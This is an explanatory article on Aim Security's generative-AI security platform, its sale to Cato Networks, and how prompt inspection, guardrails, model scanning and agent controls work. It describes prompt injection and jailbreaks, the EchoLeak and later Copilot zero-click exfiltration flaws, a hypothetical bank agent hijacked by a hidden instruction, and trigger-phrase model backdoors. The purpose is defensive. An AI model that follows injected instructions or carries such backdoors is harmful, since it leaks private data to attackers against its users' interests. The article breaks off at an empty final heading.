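# Aim Security's platform for securing companies' use of generative AI

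## What Aim Security sold and what became of it

Aim Security was an Israeli start-up that sold companies software for controlling their use of generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request. Its platform covered the AI tools that employees use at work and the AI applications that a company's own engineers build. Matan Getz and Adir Gruss founded the company in 2022 and ran it from Tel Aviv. Cato Networks, which sells networking and network security, bought it in September 2025 and has sold the technology as Cato AI Security since March 2026.

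Aim Security's software was meant for cases like the following. An employee in a bank's complaints department has forty letters to answer by the evening, so she copies the customers' names, addresses and account histories from the bank's database into a free chatbot and asks it for polite replies. A company that has no contract with the bank now holds those records, and the bank's security team doesn't know that she uses the chatbot. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists pasting strategy documents, credentials and customer data as examples of the risk in its guide *How to Build AI Prompt Guardrails* (2025).

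The chatbot in this case is shadow AI, an AI tool that employees use without their security team's approval or knowledge. When Aim launched, Getz said customers feared that a provider might train a later model on such prompts and so expose the data to anyone. Security Boulevard's *Aim Security to Limit Exposure of Sensitive Data to Generative AI Services* noted that providers generally promise not to do this, but many companies would rather not rely on that promise. Some had tried banning the tools, but Getz thought a ban would be hard to enforce.

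### Why Aim thought older tools would miss it

Banks usually already have data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which detects sensitive data leaving a company and blocks, masks or reports it. Older DLP software matches patterns, such as sixteen digits laid out like a payment card number. This suits data with a fixed format, but a prompt, the text a user gives an AI model, is free-form and can contain anything in any order.

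According to Aim Security's *Why DLP is not good enough for Secure AI Use*, a traditional DLP tool may miss an address or social security number in the middle of a sentence, and may raise a false alarm over program code full of numbers. Aim's software took the surrounding words into account. Getz went further at the launch, telling Security Boulevard that existing DLP tools could not identify sensitive data in prompts, and that Aim therefore used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do it.

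That overstates the case, because a pattern for a social security number in its normal format will find the number in a sentence as easily as in a spreadsheet cell. Patterns do miss sensitive material that has no fixed form. In the bank's case, an older tool would probably catch the account numbers but miss the letter in which a customer explains that he fell behind on his loan after a divorce.

The weakness also comes from the detection method, which DLP vendors can change. Cloudflare (2025), a large network and security company, put "AI prompt protection" into open beta as part of its DLP service on 25 August 2025, nine days before Aim's sale. Cloudflare says the feature classifies each prompt by its content and the user's intent. So by the time Cato bought Aim, AI-security start-ups were no longer the only companies offering tools that analyse what prompts mean.

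Other dangers are further from what DLP was designed to prevent. Prompt injection is text that causes a language model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. Suppose the bank has an AI assistant that summarises incoming documents, and somebody sends it one with a hidden line telling it to include other customers' details in its answer. The model receives both its real instructions and the document as text, and may follow the hidden line. A jailbreak is a related trick, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. SecurityWeek's *Aim Security Raises $18M to Secure Customers’ Implementation of AI Apps* treats the two together and lists possible results ranging from hate speech, which embarrasses the company, to users reaching functions they should not have access to.

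An injected instruction can do more harm when the AI is an agent, a system that uses tools and takes actions as well as answering in text. Besides giving a bad answer, as a chatbot would, the agent may send an email or change a record.

Software must inspect text in transit to stop a leak or an attack of this kind. One way to do this is with a proxy, a server that sits between a user or application and an AI service and can read, change or block the traffic.

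### From founding to sale

Getz and Gruss both served in Unit 8200, an intelligence unit of the Israeli military. In an interview with FinSMEs at the launch, Getz said he had been the military's deputy head of information security and had led a research and development division of 150 engineers. Gruss had commanded a military cybersecurity course and then worked as field technology chief at Laminar, a data-security start-up that Rubrik later bought. Getz became Aim's chief executive and Gruss its chief technology officer.

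Sources differ on whether Aim Security was founded in 2022 or 2023, but the evidence for 2022 is better. Cato Networks (2025) gave 2022 when it announced the purchase. In his letter on the sale, *Aim Security is joining Cato Networks!*, Getz (2025) recalled that the first software engineers joined in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. SecurityWeek had earlier given 2023, and Getz told FinSMEs in early 2024 that the company was less than a year old. Perhaps he was counting from some later formal step.

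Aim worked out of public view until 31 January 2024, when Ofer Schreiber announced the company in a post, *Ushering in the Next Revolution* (Schreiber, 2024). Schreiber is a partner at YL Ventures, the cybersecurity investment firm that led Aim's first funding round of $10 million. Aim already had paying customers when the post appeared, although almost all its staff, including the founders, had reported for military reserve duty after war broke out in October 2023.

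Aim Security raised $18 million in June 2024 in a second round led by Canaan Partners. Lennon's SecurityWeek report on the company's sale, *Cato Networks Acquires AI Security Firm Aim Security*, mistakenly dates the round to June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks acquires Aim Security to expand AI security capabilities* (2025) gives the date as June 2024. Aim Security's own headline announcing the round described the company as only four months out of stealth, which also points to about June 2024, and SecurityWeek's coverage at the time gave the same lead investor and the same interval since the launch. There can't have been another $18 million round in 2025, because SiliconANGLE counted $28 million over two rounds at the time of the sale, which is the first $10 million plus a single $18 million round.

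Cato bought Aim on 3 September 2025, for $350 million according to press reports. It was Cato's first acquisition. Cato's main business is secure access service edge (SASE), a cloud service that combines a company's networking and network security. Offices, data centres and staff at home connect through Cato's network, where Cato can inspect the traffic. Getz wrote that the entire Aim team would join Cato and that he would report directly to Shlomo Kramer, Cato's chief executive. In *Securing AI Transformation*, Kramer (2025) promised customers that Aim would stay on sale as a separate product for the time being and would become part of Cato's platform by early 2026. He also denied that the technology was "simply DLP repackaged for AI". The difference is small for pasted customer records, since Getz had presented the launch product as DLP that uses language models, but it is much clearer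 for prompt injection.

### "AI you use" and "AI you build"

At its launch, Aim described three ways companies adopt generative AI. Help Net Security's *Aim Security raises $10 million* lists them: staff use public tools, companies install AI assistants connected to their internal data, and developers put AI into the company's own applications. Aim later reduced these to two headings, "AI you use" and "AI you build". Aim Security's *Covering Every AI Security Use Case* has ten entries. Three are only under the first heading and five only under the second. The other two, measuring how far AI has spread through the company and keeping an audit record of interactions, are under both.

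The main product under "AI you use" was Aim for End-Users. An earlier version of the website had a page for the same purpose, Aim Security's *Secure AI Use*. The product found the AI tools employees were using, checked their inputs and outputs against the company's policies, and reported on who used what. It also covered programmers' coding assistants. Aim Security's *AIM FOR END-USERS* also advertised a chat portal that a company could brand as its own and offer to staff in place of public chatbots. In the bank's case, Aim offered to discover the unapproved chatbot, block or anonymize the customer records before they left the bank, and give the employee a safer place to write her forty letters.

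"AI you build" covers homegrown applications, the applications or agents that a company builds itself on top of a language model, such as the bank's own customer-service chatbot. Aim sold two products for them, which differ mostly in timing.

The AI Firewall supplied runtime guardrails, which check prompts, responses or actions while an application is running. In *AI-FIREWALL*, Aim Security promised protection against data leaks, prompt injection and harmful content, with little work for developers. Its home page, *Secure Your AI Transformation*, called the same function "AI Runtime Protection".

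AI security posture management (AI-SPM) means listing a company's models, agents and data sets and checking them for weaknesses, mostly before they go into use. A bank that downloads a free model, for instance, would want to know whether somebody has planted a backdoor in it. Aim Security's *AI-SPM* described a scanner that ran a model in an isolated environment and traced its operations. Aim's product also carried out red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, and checked a company's AI against rules such as the European Union's AI Act.

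Agents fall under both headings. Aim filed agents that a company builds under "AI you build". But employees also run agents, often on their own machines. Cato Networks counted the coding tool Cursor as employee use, along with local agents that connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Aim Security's *Enterprise-Grade Security for Your AI Agents* therefore drew on the whole range of protections: a log of each agent's reasoning and actions, checks on its permissions, and guardrails while it runs, which Aim called "Aim Guards". Aim used "Guard", as Cato now does, to mean a configured checkpoint that applies guardrails to one homegrown application.

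### The products under Cato's name

In February 2026, Cato's staff told customers to expect Cato AI Security to be generally available early in the second quarter, with early access perhaps from mid-March (Cato Networks, *Professional Services AMA*, 2026). On 17 March, two weeks before that quarter began, Cato Networks (2026) announced that it was generally available worldwide. The service appeared in the release notes for Cato's management console on 30 March (Cato Networks, *Product Updates*, 2026).

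Those notes divided the service into AI for End Users and AI for Applications, which is Aim's old division under new names. Cato now licenses the two separately and per user, according to Cato Networks' *Getting Started with AI Security*. A company concerned only about its employees' use of chatbots can therefore buy the first licence without the second.

Cato has since changed the product names again. The current range appears in the website menu on the page for *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), security research that Cato published on 3 December 2026. AI Security for End Users is now AI Security for Workforce, although its link still contains "ai-security-for-end-users". The products correspond roughly as follows.

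| Aim's product in 2025 | Aim's heading | Cato's name in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for End-Users | AI you use | AI Security for Workforce |
| AI Firewall | AI you build | Cato AI-Firewall, within AI Security for Applications |
| AI-SPM | AI you build | Partly AI Security for Applications, partly AI Red Teaming |
| Agent security | Mostly AI you build | AI Security for Agents |

The AI-SPM row is the loosest match because Cato's menu has no entry of that name and the functions are split between entries. Cato Networks' *AI Security for Applications* includes the inventory of applications and agents and the scans before production, while red-teaming has its own entry. Cato has also added products since the purchase, including Cato AI Endpoint in October 2026. *Cato Networks launches endpoint client* (Sencicle, 2026) describes it as a lightweight client for governing employees' use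 of AI in browsers, desktop applications and local agents.

At least some of Aim's software appears to remain in use under these names. Cato Networks said in March 2026 that AI Security brought capabilities from the Aim purchase into its platform, and quoted Getz as its vice president of AI security. Cato's setup instructions, *Integrating Your AI Gateway with Cato*, give customers a few lines of configuration to paste into LiteLLM, an AI gateway (software that routes a company's model requests through one point). The web address in those lines belongs to Cato, but the setting that selects the guardrail still reads "guardrail: aim".

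This is good evidence that customers' systems still connect through an interface made for Aim. It is weaker evidence about what happens to a prompt after that, because Cato could replace all the detection software without changing that line. Cato planned some changes from the start. In 2025 Kramer wrote about building Aim's inspection technology into the software that enforces security rules across Cato's network, and in March 2026 Cato announced that it had put Nvidia graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, into the network's more than 85 sites. Cato's 2026 manuals are therefore a reliable guide to what Cato sells now, but only an approximate guide to what an Aim customer had in 2025.

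## Finding employees' AI use and keeping data out of prompts

A bank may not know that an employee uses a free chatbot, and may be unable to stop her from pasting customer records into it. Software can find the chatbot just by recognising where traffic is going, but it has to read the prompt to keep the records out.

### Finding the tools

In 2025 Aim Security claimed that it could instantly identify every AI application a customer's employees had adopted. In Cato Networks' manual, *What is Shadow AI Discovery* describes a more modest capability. It says Cato recognises AI services, including AI features inside other software, by their signatures, domain names and traffic patterns. Cato records who used which service, from where, how often and how heavily. At this stage it doesn't read prompts or answers, and by default it blocks nothing. The bank would learn that somebody in the complaints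 department had used a chatbot forty times in an afternoon, but not that she had pasted in account histories.

The type of account also matters, because a business may have a contract that covers its company accounts but not an employee's free one. Cato Networks told customers in February 2026 that it could distinguish free, paid and enterprise versions of a tool using the traffic, the login information in web requests, or a direct connection to the provider.

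All this depends on traffic passing through Cato's network, so it can't detect an employee using a chatbot on her own phone over a mobile connection.

Cato has a separate method for finding coding agents, a script called Scout that runs on the developer's computer and lists the AI tools it finds. Scout doesn't need a proxy or decryption. Cato Networks' *Understanding Scouts and Agent Controls* recommends running it every six hours, so the list can be hours out of date.

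### Where the platform can read a prompt

Cato usually inspects prompts through its proxy, which can read them from desktop programs as well as browsers if the company's traffic goes through Cato. The proxy must first decrypt the traffic using TLS inspection (TLS is the standard encryption for web traffic). If the company has switched TLS inspection off for its account, the rules on prompts don't inspect anything, according to Cato Networks' *Working with the User Interaction Policy*. The proxy also can't read prompts from devices whose traffic doesn't go through Cato, such as a contractor's laptop.

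Cato offers a browser plugin for those devices. The plugin sends the prompt from the web page to Cato for inspection, then blocks it or masks the sensitive parts before the AI model receives anything. A pop-up tells the employee what happened. According to Cato Networks' *What is the AI Security Browser Plugin*, the plugin works only in Chrome, Edge and other Chromium browsers, and only with the AI applications that Cato supports. It therefore doesn't cover Firefox, desktop programs or unsupported chatbots. An employer can stop staff from removing the plugin, but would need another control to stop them from opening a different browser.

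Cato gets records of ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft 365 Copilot use from the AI provider, without intercepting anything, through an API (an interface through which programs exchange data). For ChatGPT, it fetches the conversation history with a read-only key. It also lists the custom assistants that employees have built and checks them for more than 100 kinds of misconfiguration, according to Cato Networks' *ChatGPT Integration with AI Security*. The Copilot connection is also read-only, and Cato Networks' *Azure M365 Copilot Integration with AI Security* notes that it returns no data if nobody in the company has a Copilot licence. Both connections miss personal accounts, including the one in the bank's complaints department. Cato Networks' *API Integrations Overview* presents such connections as a way to collect and keep conversations for later analysis.

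Cato AI Endpoint, the client that Cato launched in October 2026, inspects prompts and responses on the device. Sencicle reported that the client sends only AI traffic to Cato, so a company can use it alongside another supplier's network security. It doesn't cover devices where it isn't installed, which again leaves out the employee's own phone.

The launch also casts doubt on an older claim that Cato catches every AI interaction because it "sits at the top of the network." Cato's product page, *AI Security for End Users*, quotes an executive at MoonPay, a customer, making this claim. If it were true, Cato would have had little reason to build the client. Chris DePuy, an industry analyst at 650 Group, said at the time of the launch that desktop applications and local agents were creating blind spots for security teams that rely on the network.

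Scout can recognise thirteen coding agents, but Cato can block activity in only four: Cursor, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex. For those four, Cato Networks' *Configuring the Coding Agents Policy* describes rules for the developer's messages and separate rules for the agent's use of tools. A company can, for example, stop an agent from passing a password to an outside service.

### How Cato decides that a prompt breaks the rules

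Whichever route a prompt takes, the decision starts with detectors, each of which checks text for one kind of content, such as email addresses or attempted jailbreaks. Cato supplies detectors for personal identifiers, program code, sensitive business information and other categories. A company can add its own with a regular expression, which describes a text pattern such as "two letters followed by eight digits".

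An administrator groups detectors into a profile and chooses whether "any" or "all" of them must match. Cato Networks' *Configuring AI Security Engine Profiles* gives the example of a company that wants to keep personal data out of public AI tools. Its profile contains the detectors for names, identity numbers, email addresses and phone numbers, plus a regular expression for the company's customer account numbers. The company needs to choose "any", because with "all" the profile would match only prompts that contained all five kinds of data. A prompt containing only a list of email addresses, for example, would not match.

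The administrator can also set each detector's confidence level and list strings for it to ignore. A higher confidence level produces fewer alerts, and a larger share of them are correct, but the detector misses more violations. The bank might exclude the address of its own complaints department, which appears in every letter.

The last step is to attach the profile to a rule, which sets the users and applications it covers and the action to take. Several rules can share one profile, so changing the profile affects all of them.

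Like older DLP software, regular expressions miss sensitive material that has no fixed format. For this material, Cato has custom topic detectors, which an administrator defines in ordinary language. They assess what a prompt is about and what the user is trying to do. The bank could define one as "sharing a customer's family or money troubles with an outside service", which might catch the letter about the divorce.

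Cato Networks allows only five of these detectors per account, each with a definition of 3 to 50 words, and has so far released the feature only to selected customers. Broad definitions match too many harmless prompts and narrow ones miss real violations, so Cato advises customers to describe an action ("extracting credentials from internal systems") instead of naming a subject. Five detectors are not many for a bank that also has merger plans, staff disputes and legal advice to protect. The topic detectors also don't work in the rules for coding agents, so if a developer pasted the same letter into Cursor, those rules would detect only the names and numbers in it.

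### What happens to a matching prompt

A rule can take one of four actions. The two that anonymize data depend on whether the matching detector can mask what it found.

| Action | Detector can mask the content | Detector can't mask the content |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nothing reaches the AI provider | Nothing reaches the AI provider |
| Monitor | The full prompt goes through and Cato records it | The full prompt goes through and Cato records it |
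| Anonymize and block | The masked prompt goes through | Nothing reaches the AI provider |
| Anonymize and monitor | The masked prompt goes through | The full prompt goes through and Cato records it |

"Anonymize and monitor" protects less than its name suggests, because content that Cato can't mask still leaves the company.

Suppose the bank employee asks for a polite reply to a customer and includes the customer's email address and account number. The bank's profile has a detector for each, joined by "any". If her computer is on the bank's network, the prompt passes through Cato's proxy, which decrypts it and finds both items. Under "block", Cato stops the prompt. Under "anonymize and block", Cato masks what it can. If the bank's own detector for account numbers doesn't support masking, the cautious outcome would be for Cato to stop the whole prompt, but the bank should test this in the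 Playground, Cato's page for trying out detectors, before relying on it.

If she is working at home on a bank laptop that isn't connected to Cato, the plugin can do the same job, as long as she uses a supported chatbot and browser.

If she types the request into Microsoft 365 Copilot and the bank has only the read-only connection, Microsoft receives the full prompt and Copilot answers it. Cato retrieves the conversation afterwards and can flag it, but rules on such connections allow only the "monitor" action. The harm is smaller because the bank has presumably agreed terms with Microsoft for its customers' data.

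Files are harder to check than typed text. In February 2026, Cato's staff said the software could block an upload but not fully inspect the file. They planned to add text recognition for files and images later that year, and still recommended DLP software for full file handling, although Aim Security had earlier urged customers to "throw away your DLP". Cato's product page now advertises inspection of "every prompt, response, and upload in real time", which goes well beyond what its staff described in February. A buyer should ask which file types this includes and whether it covers screenshots. Until the bank has that answer, the safe rule is to block employees from uploading customer spreadsheets.

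### Why half the alerts can be false

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when violations are rare. In an invented example, a large company's employees send 100,000 prompts a day, of which 1% break the rules. The detectors catch 95% of the violations and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless prompts. The company then gets 950 true alerts from the 1,000 violations and 990 false ones from the 99,000 harmless prompts, so more than half of its alerts are wrong. The detectors also miss 50 violations.

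The errors carry over into the statistics that managers read. Cato Networks' *AI Security for End Users Overview Dashboard* describes a display that shows the percentage of AI interactions that resulted in a violation. In this example, the display would show 1.94%, almost twice the true rate.

Raising the confidence level reduces false alerts but lets more violations through. If the stricter setting caught 80% of violations and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts (again invented figures), there would be 800 true alerts and 99 false ones a day, but 200 violations would be missed. The right setting depends on the action. A false alarm under "monitor" takes up some of an analyst's time, whereas under "block" it interrupts somebody's work, so it makes sense to run a new rule on "monitor" first.

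Cato Networks' *Monitoring and Analytics with Session Explorer* explains how administrators can see which detectors ran on a prompt, rerun the session with the current settings, and report errors to Cato. This works better for false alarms than for missed violations, since somebody has to notice one before they can report it.

Aim's published figures don't show how accurate its platform is. On its product page, Aim claimed 10 million AI interactions, 300,000 AI users and 15 "use cases unblocked", beside a link to the story of one customer, MIO Partners. The first two figures work out to about 33 interactions per user over an unstated period. The figures measure how much people used AI and don't indicate how many leaks Aim stopped.

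### Could monitoring have stopped the Copilot leaks?

In the cases described so far, data leaks because an employee puts it into a prompt, but Aim's best-known research concerned a leak in which the employee does nothing wrong. Its research team, Aim Labs, disclosed a flaw in Copilot that it named EchoLeak on 11 June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

Copilot answers questions by searching an employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explained that an outsider could send an email containing instructions for the model. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an ordinary question, it could pass private data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and fixed it on its own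 servers, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft told Aim that no customers had been affected.

In a blog entry, Simon Willison described EchoLeak as a new version of an attack already seen in a dozen other products. He argued that the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out.

The events of 2026 support him. On 3 December Simonovich published three more flaws in Copilot, found by the same research team, now called Cato AI Labs. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that each attack again began with an email the victim didn't need to open. The data got out through Copilot's features for displaying images, creating documents and running code. Microsoft's filter against injected instructions stopped none of the attacks. Cato reported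 the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them on its own servers between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers.

A bank using Cato's read-only connection to Copilot could not have prevented any of these leaks. The employee's own prompt was harmless, so the detectors had nothing to find in it. The hostile text reached the model inside Microsoft's service, and Cato could read the conversation only afterwards. At best, the bank would have learned of the data loss sooner from an alert.

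The proxy might have done slightly better, because in EchoLeak and the image flaw the data left when the employee's browser displayed Copilot's answer. A proxy that checked the answer first could in principle have stopped the leak if it recognised the danger. In the other two flaws, the data left from Microsoft's servers and never crossed the customer's network. Ravia's view was that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak.

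Ravia also wrote that Aim had since developed a real-time guardrail against this type of attack, for use with any AI agent. Such a guardrail has to check the retrieved email before the model reads it. A company can use a Guard to add this check to an application it builds itself. Cato can also run the check for agents on employees' computers, and Cato Networks' *What is Local AI Agents Security* names EchoLeak as an example of the attacks Cato means to block this way. But Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and Cato's read-only access doesn't let it intervene before the model reads the email.

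When a customer asked whether Cato could monitor prompt injection arriving by email, Cato's staff answered in February 2026 that AI Security could detect such attempts. That may be true, but detecting an attack over a read-only connection doesn't stop it. Detection is also difficult, because Ravia's test email could pass for ordinary instructions to the person receiving it. The staff gave no detection rate. Aim and Cato helped Copilot users most by reporting the flaws to Microsoft, which protected Microsoft's customers whether or not they had bought Aim's software.

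### What employees give up in privacy

Cato has to receive a prompt to inspect it. The bank was worried that an outside company held its customers' records, and inspection sends the same records to another outside company, though one the bank has chosen and has a contract with. Techzine's *Cato Networks claims to be the first SASE platform* reports that Cato runs its analysis at its own network sites instead of handing it to an outside cloud provider, which at least limits the number of companies involved.

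Cato also decrypts traffic to any application covered by its rules on AI prompts, even if the company has exempted that application from decryption. Companies often exempt some websites, such as those for health or personal banking, so that they can't read what staff do there. If an administrator leaves a prompt rule's application setting at "any", the rule covers every AI application that Cato supports. An employee might then ask a medical question of a chatbot that she believes is exempt, and Cato would inspect it.

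Administrators with a special permission can read employees' prompts, and Cato logs each time they do. They can also open a page on any employee. Cato Networks' *Monitoring via the AI Users Page* gives two examples. In one, an administrator notices that John Doe has many violations, reads the prompts that caused them and talks to him about proper use. In the other, the administrator examines the record of Jane Doe, who works in loan approvals, because she uses AI a lot, even though she has broken no rules. Cato also suggests reading employees' questions to find gaps in their knowledge, which has more to do with managing staff than with preventing leaks.

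The permission and the log restrict who reads the prompts, but they don't reduce what the system collects. A company that keeps conversations for audit keeps a second copy of any customer records in them, and it has to protect that copy too.

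## Protecting the AI applications a company builds

A bank's engineers decide where its own customer-service chatbot sends text, so they can add checks to it, which they can't do inside Microsoft's Copilot. They can examine the chatbot before release, check its traffic while it runs, or both.

Runtime guardrails check live traffic, while AI-SPM examines models, data and settings, mostly before release. An engineer might download a free model whose file hides a program that copies passwords from any computer that loads it. A scan of the file might find the program, but a guardrail would miss it because it reads only prompts, answers and actions. Even if the model is clean, a customer might type a prompt that tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing somebody else's balance. Tests before release might have warned the bank that such prompts work, but only a guardrail can stop one when it arrives.

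### Three ways to connect a guard

Aim Security's *Runtime protection for the AI apps you build* promised integration in five minutes with little disruption for developers. The actual work depends on the type of guard, and Cato Networks' *Configuring and Monitoring a Guard* lists three types.

| Guard type | Route of the prompt | Who enforces the decision | What the engineers change |
|---|---|---|---|
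| Proxy | From the application through Cato to the AI provider | Cato | The address to which the application sends its requests, and its login details |
| API | The application sends the text to Cato for a verdict and calls the AI provider itself | The application | The application's code, which must ask for the verdict and obey it |
| AI gateway | From the application through the company's gateway, which consults Cato | The gateway | The gateway's settings |

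With a proxy guard, Cato can stop a prompt whatever the application's code does afterwards. For some services, it can also inspect the model's answer. Cato Networks' *Working with AI Security Guards* lists the supported services, which include those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and any other that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Because every request goes through Cato, an outage at Cato could stop the bank's chatbot.

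An API guard only reports what it found. If the developers forget to check the verdict in one part of the chatbot, the prompt goes to the model even though Cato flagged it. But the developers also have more choice about what happens next. For example, the chatbot could ask the customer to rephrase the question or pass the conversation to a member of staff.

According to Cato Networks' *Overview of Workflow for AI Security Guards for Custom AI Applications*, a newly connected guard only records traffic until an administrator creates and publishes rules for it to enforce. A bank that connects a guard to its chatbot but publishes no rules will see the chatbot's conversations in the log and may wrongly conclude that Cato is blocking attacks.

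Each rule specifies the guards it covers, the detector profile to use, the action to take and the direction of traffic to inspect. A rule that inspects only prompts won't catch a customer's balance in an answer.

According to Cato Networks' *Working with the Guards Interaction Policy*, the order of the rules for Cato's guards makes no difference, and if several rules match, the strictest action applies. Many network firewalls instead apply the first rule that matches, so administrators put exceptions at the top of the list. Suppose the bank blocks personal data in all its applications but wants only to monitor it in the complaints assistant, which needs customers' names. Adding a "monitor" rule for the assistant would not stop the blocking, because the "block" rule would still match. The administrator has to remove the assistant's guard from the "block" rule.

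### An email address and a question about the weather

LiteLLM's setup page *Cato Networks* gives a worked example of a gateway guard. An administrator creates the guard in Cato's console and sets a rule against personal data. An engineer then adds a few lines to LiteLLM's configuration file to name the guard and specify when it runs, which in this example is both before and after the call to the model.

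The first test prompt is a greeting followed by an email address. The guard detects the address, and LiteLLM rejects the request with error 400, the standard web code for a bad request. The second prompt is a question about the weather. The guard detects no problem, and the model replies that it can't give live weather updates.

The error message in the first test repeats the full email address, so an application that saves its error messages would also save the data that the rule was meant to keep out.

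Refusing every email address would also make a customer-service chatbot hard to use, since customers often give one to identify themselves. Masking suits this case better. Dayforce, which sells payroll and personnel software, put Cato AI Security inline with an AI agent that it sells to customers. On Cato Networks' product page, Nithin Reddy, Dayforce's vice president of security, says the software masked sensitive data that customers had unintentionally typed into the chat. Cato chose this testimonial, and Reddy doesn't say how much sensitive data the software missed.

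LiteLLM can also run the guard's check at the same time as the model call. If, for illustration, the check takes 0.3 seconds and the model takes 2 seconds, the customer waits 2 seconds instead of 2.3. However, the AI provider receives the prompt before the guard can block it. This may be acceptable for a jailbreak, because the gateway can still withhold the answer. For prompts containing customer records, a check before the call is safer, because a simultaneous check can't stop the data from leaving the bank.

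A check after the call can catch an answer that contains somebody else's data. An innocent question can produce such an answer, so checking the question alone would not find it.

Copying the sample configuration unchanged is risky because it includes an optional line that switches off certificate verification, which confirms that LiteLLM is really talking to Cato. Without it, somebody who intercepted the connection could pose as Cato, read the prompts and approve all of them. The sample also keeps the default setting, which leaves embeddings uninspected. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and applications use embeddings to search documents. If the bank sends its complaint letters to an outside provider for embedding, the guard won't inspect the letters until an engineer turns this inspection on.

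LiteLLM's older page, *Aim Security*, has the same two test prompts but tells the administrator to choose an API guard. In that setup, LiteLLM was just the application that requested the verdict and acted on it, so Cato's separate gateway type looks more like a clearer label than a new method. The Aim version also allowed different rules for different users if the application sent each user's email address with the request.

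### Keeping the inspection in-house with Outpost

Some companies can't send customers' data to a security supplier's cloud because the law or their own rules forbid it. Aim offered these companies Outpost, a version of the guard that they host themselves, and Cato still sells it. To use it with LiteLLM, an engineer installs Outpost and enters its address in the configuration file in place of Cato's.

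Cato Networks' *Cato AI Security for Applications* says Outpost applies the same policies locally and sends no sensitive data to the cloud, while administrators keep "centralized visibility and control". A buyer should ask how much of a flagged prompt appears in the central console. Outpost runs only the inspection locally, so if the bank's chatbot uses an OpenAI model, OpenAI still receives every prompt the guard allows. To keep everything in-house, the bank would also have to run the model itself.

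### Examining models before release

The inventory in Aim Security's 2025 AI-SPM product included notebooks (files in which data scientists combine code, results and notes) and traced where each model and data set came from. If the bank learned that somebody had tampered with a popular free model, it could use the inventory to find which of its applications relied on that model. Aim said the product connected to the three largest cloud providers and to specialist AI platforms such as Databricks and H2O. A model on an engineer's own laptop could still be missing from such an inventory.

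The product then scanned the models. A static scanner reads a model file without running it and looks for suspicious contents, such as commands that don't belong there. This is quick and safe, but an attacker can disguise the commands. Aim's dynamic scanner monitored the model as it ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment. If a disguised program tried to open a network connection when the model loaded, the scanner could detect the attempt however well the code was hidden. Aim said this method found backdoors that static scanners miss, but its page gives no test results.

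A sandbox helps less against a second kind of backdoor, in which an attacker trains a model to behave normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase, and then to give a harmful answer. The model contains no hidden program and does the same kind of arithmetic for the harmful answer as for any other, so tracing its operations may show nothing unusual. A tester who doesn't know the phrase is also unlikely to trigger the harmful answer.

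Aim's automated red-teaming sent simulated attacks to a company's models. Cato's version uses attacks written by Cato AI Labs and ranks the findings by their likely impact. A successful attack reveals a weakness that the company can fix before release, but even if every attack fails, others could still work. Cato describes testing the models that applications run on, but an application such as a bank's chatbot also has its own instructions, documents and tools. A model that resists an attack when tested alone may fail to resist it once it has access to customer records.

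The company that sells the guardrail also owns the laboratory that writes the attacks, so the guardrail's detectors may do better against those attacks than against attacks written by outsiders. A bank that wants to know how well the guardrail works should have somebody else attack it.

### What a compliance check can show

Aim's product also tested a company's AI against the EU AI Act, ISO 42001, MITRE ATLAS and a framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Of these, only the EU AI Act is a law. ISO 42001 is a voluntary standard for managing AI within an organisation, although Aim listed it under regulations. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance on handling risk, and MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems.

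Software can check some of what these documents require. It can look for missing logs, models of unknown origin and excessive permissions, and try the kinds of attacks ATLAS describes. But it can't judge whether the bank has a good reason to let AI assess loan applications, or whether the staff who review the results understand them. The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for systems that assess people's creditworthiness than for most chatbots, so somebody who knows what a system is for has to decide which requirements apply.

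If the bank's chatbot passes, the bank has evidence that certain records and settings are in place. The chatbot could still reveal a customer's balance, and the required log would only record the disclosure.

### Controlling what an agent does

Because an agent acts on its own output, a guard has to check its actions as well as its text.

To send an email, for example, a language model writes a request that names a tool and gives details such as the recipient and the text. The application carries out this tool call and returns the result to the model. The request and the result both pass between the application and the model, so a proxy guard can inspect them on the way. Cato's guards can apply rules to prompts, responses, tool inputs and tool outputs.

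Suppose the bank builds an agent that reads complaint letters, looks up accounts and emails replies. One letter contains a hidden instruction to send the last ten customers' account histories to an outside address. The agent opens the letter with a tool, so the guard can inspect the text as a tool output before it reaches the model. Cato Networks' *What is AI Security for Agents* lists hostile text that arrives through a tool among the main risks of agents. If the guard misses the instruction and the model follows it, the guard can still inspect the model's call to send the email. A detector for account numbers could flag the message, and the guard could block the call before the application sends anything.

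The bank could also restrict the email tool so that it sends only to the address on a customer's file. This would stop the theft even if every detector failed to recognise the attack.

Reddy's account of Dayforce's approach, on the page for Cato Networks' *AI Security for Agents*, supports this. Reddy says an agent that goes rogue can't do much harm if the company controls its access and the data it can reach. Dayforce therefore concentrates on identity, permissions and data boundaries, and Reddy credits Cato with "the visibility we need". By this account, Dayforce relies mainly on access limits for protection and uses Cato's software to see whether they are working.

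Cato Networks' *Monitoring AI Agents* describes two sources of that visibility: a record of each session's prompts, answers, tool calls and violations, and an inventory of the agents and tools on employees' computers. Administrators can mark a tool as unsanctioned, and a policy can then block agents from using it or raise an alert. In 2025 Aim Security also offered to log an agent's reasoning and each point at which a person approved an action. These records help the bank reconstruct an incident but don't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

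### AgentSense and the $10,000 challenge

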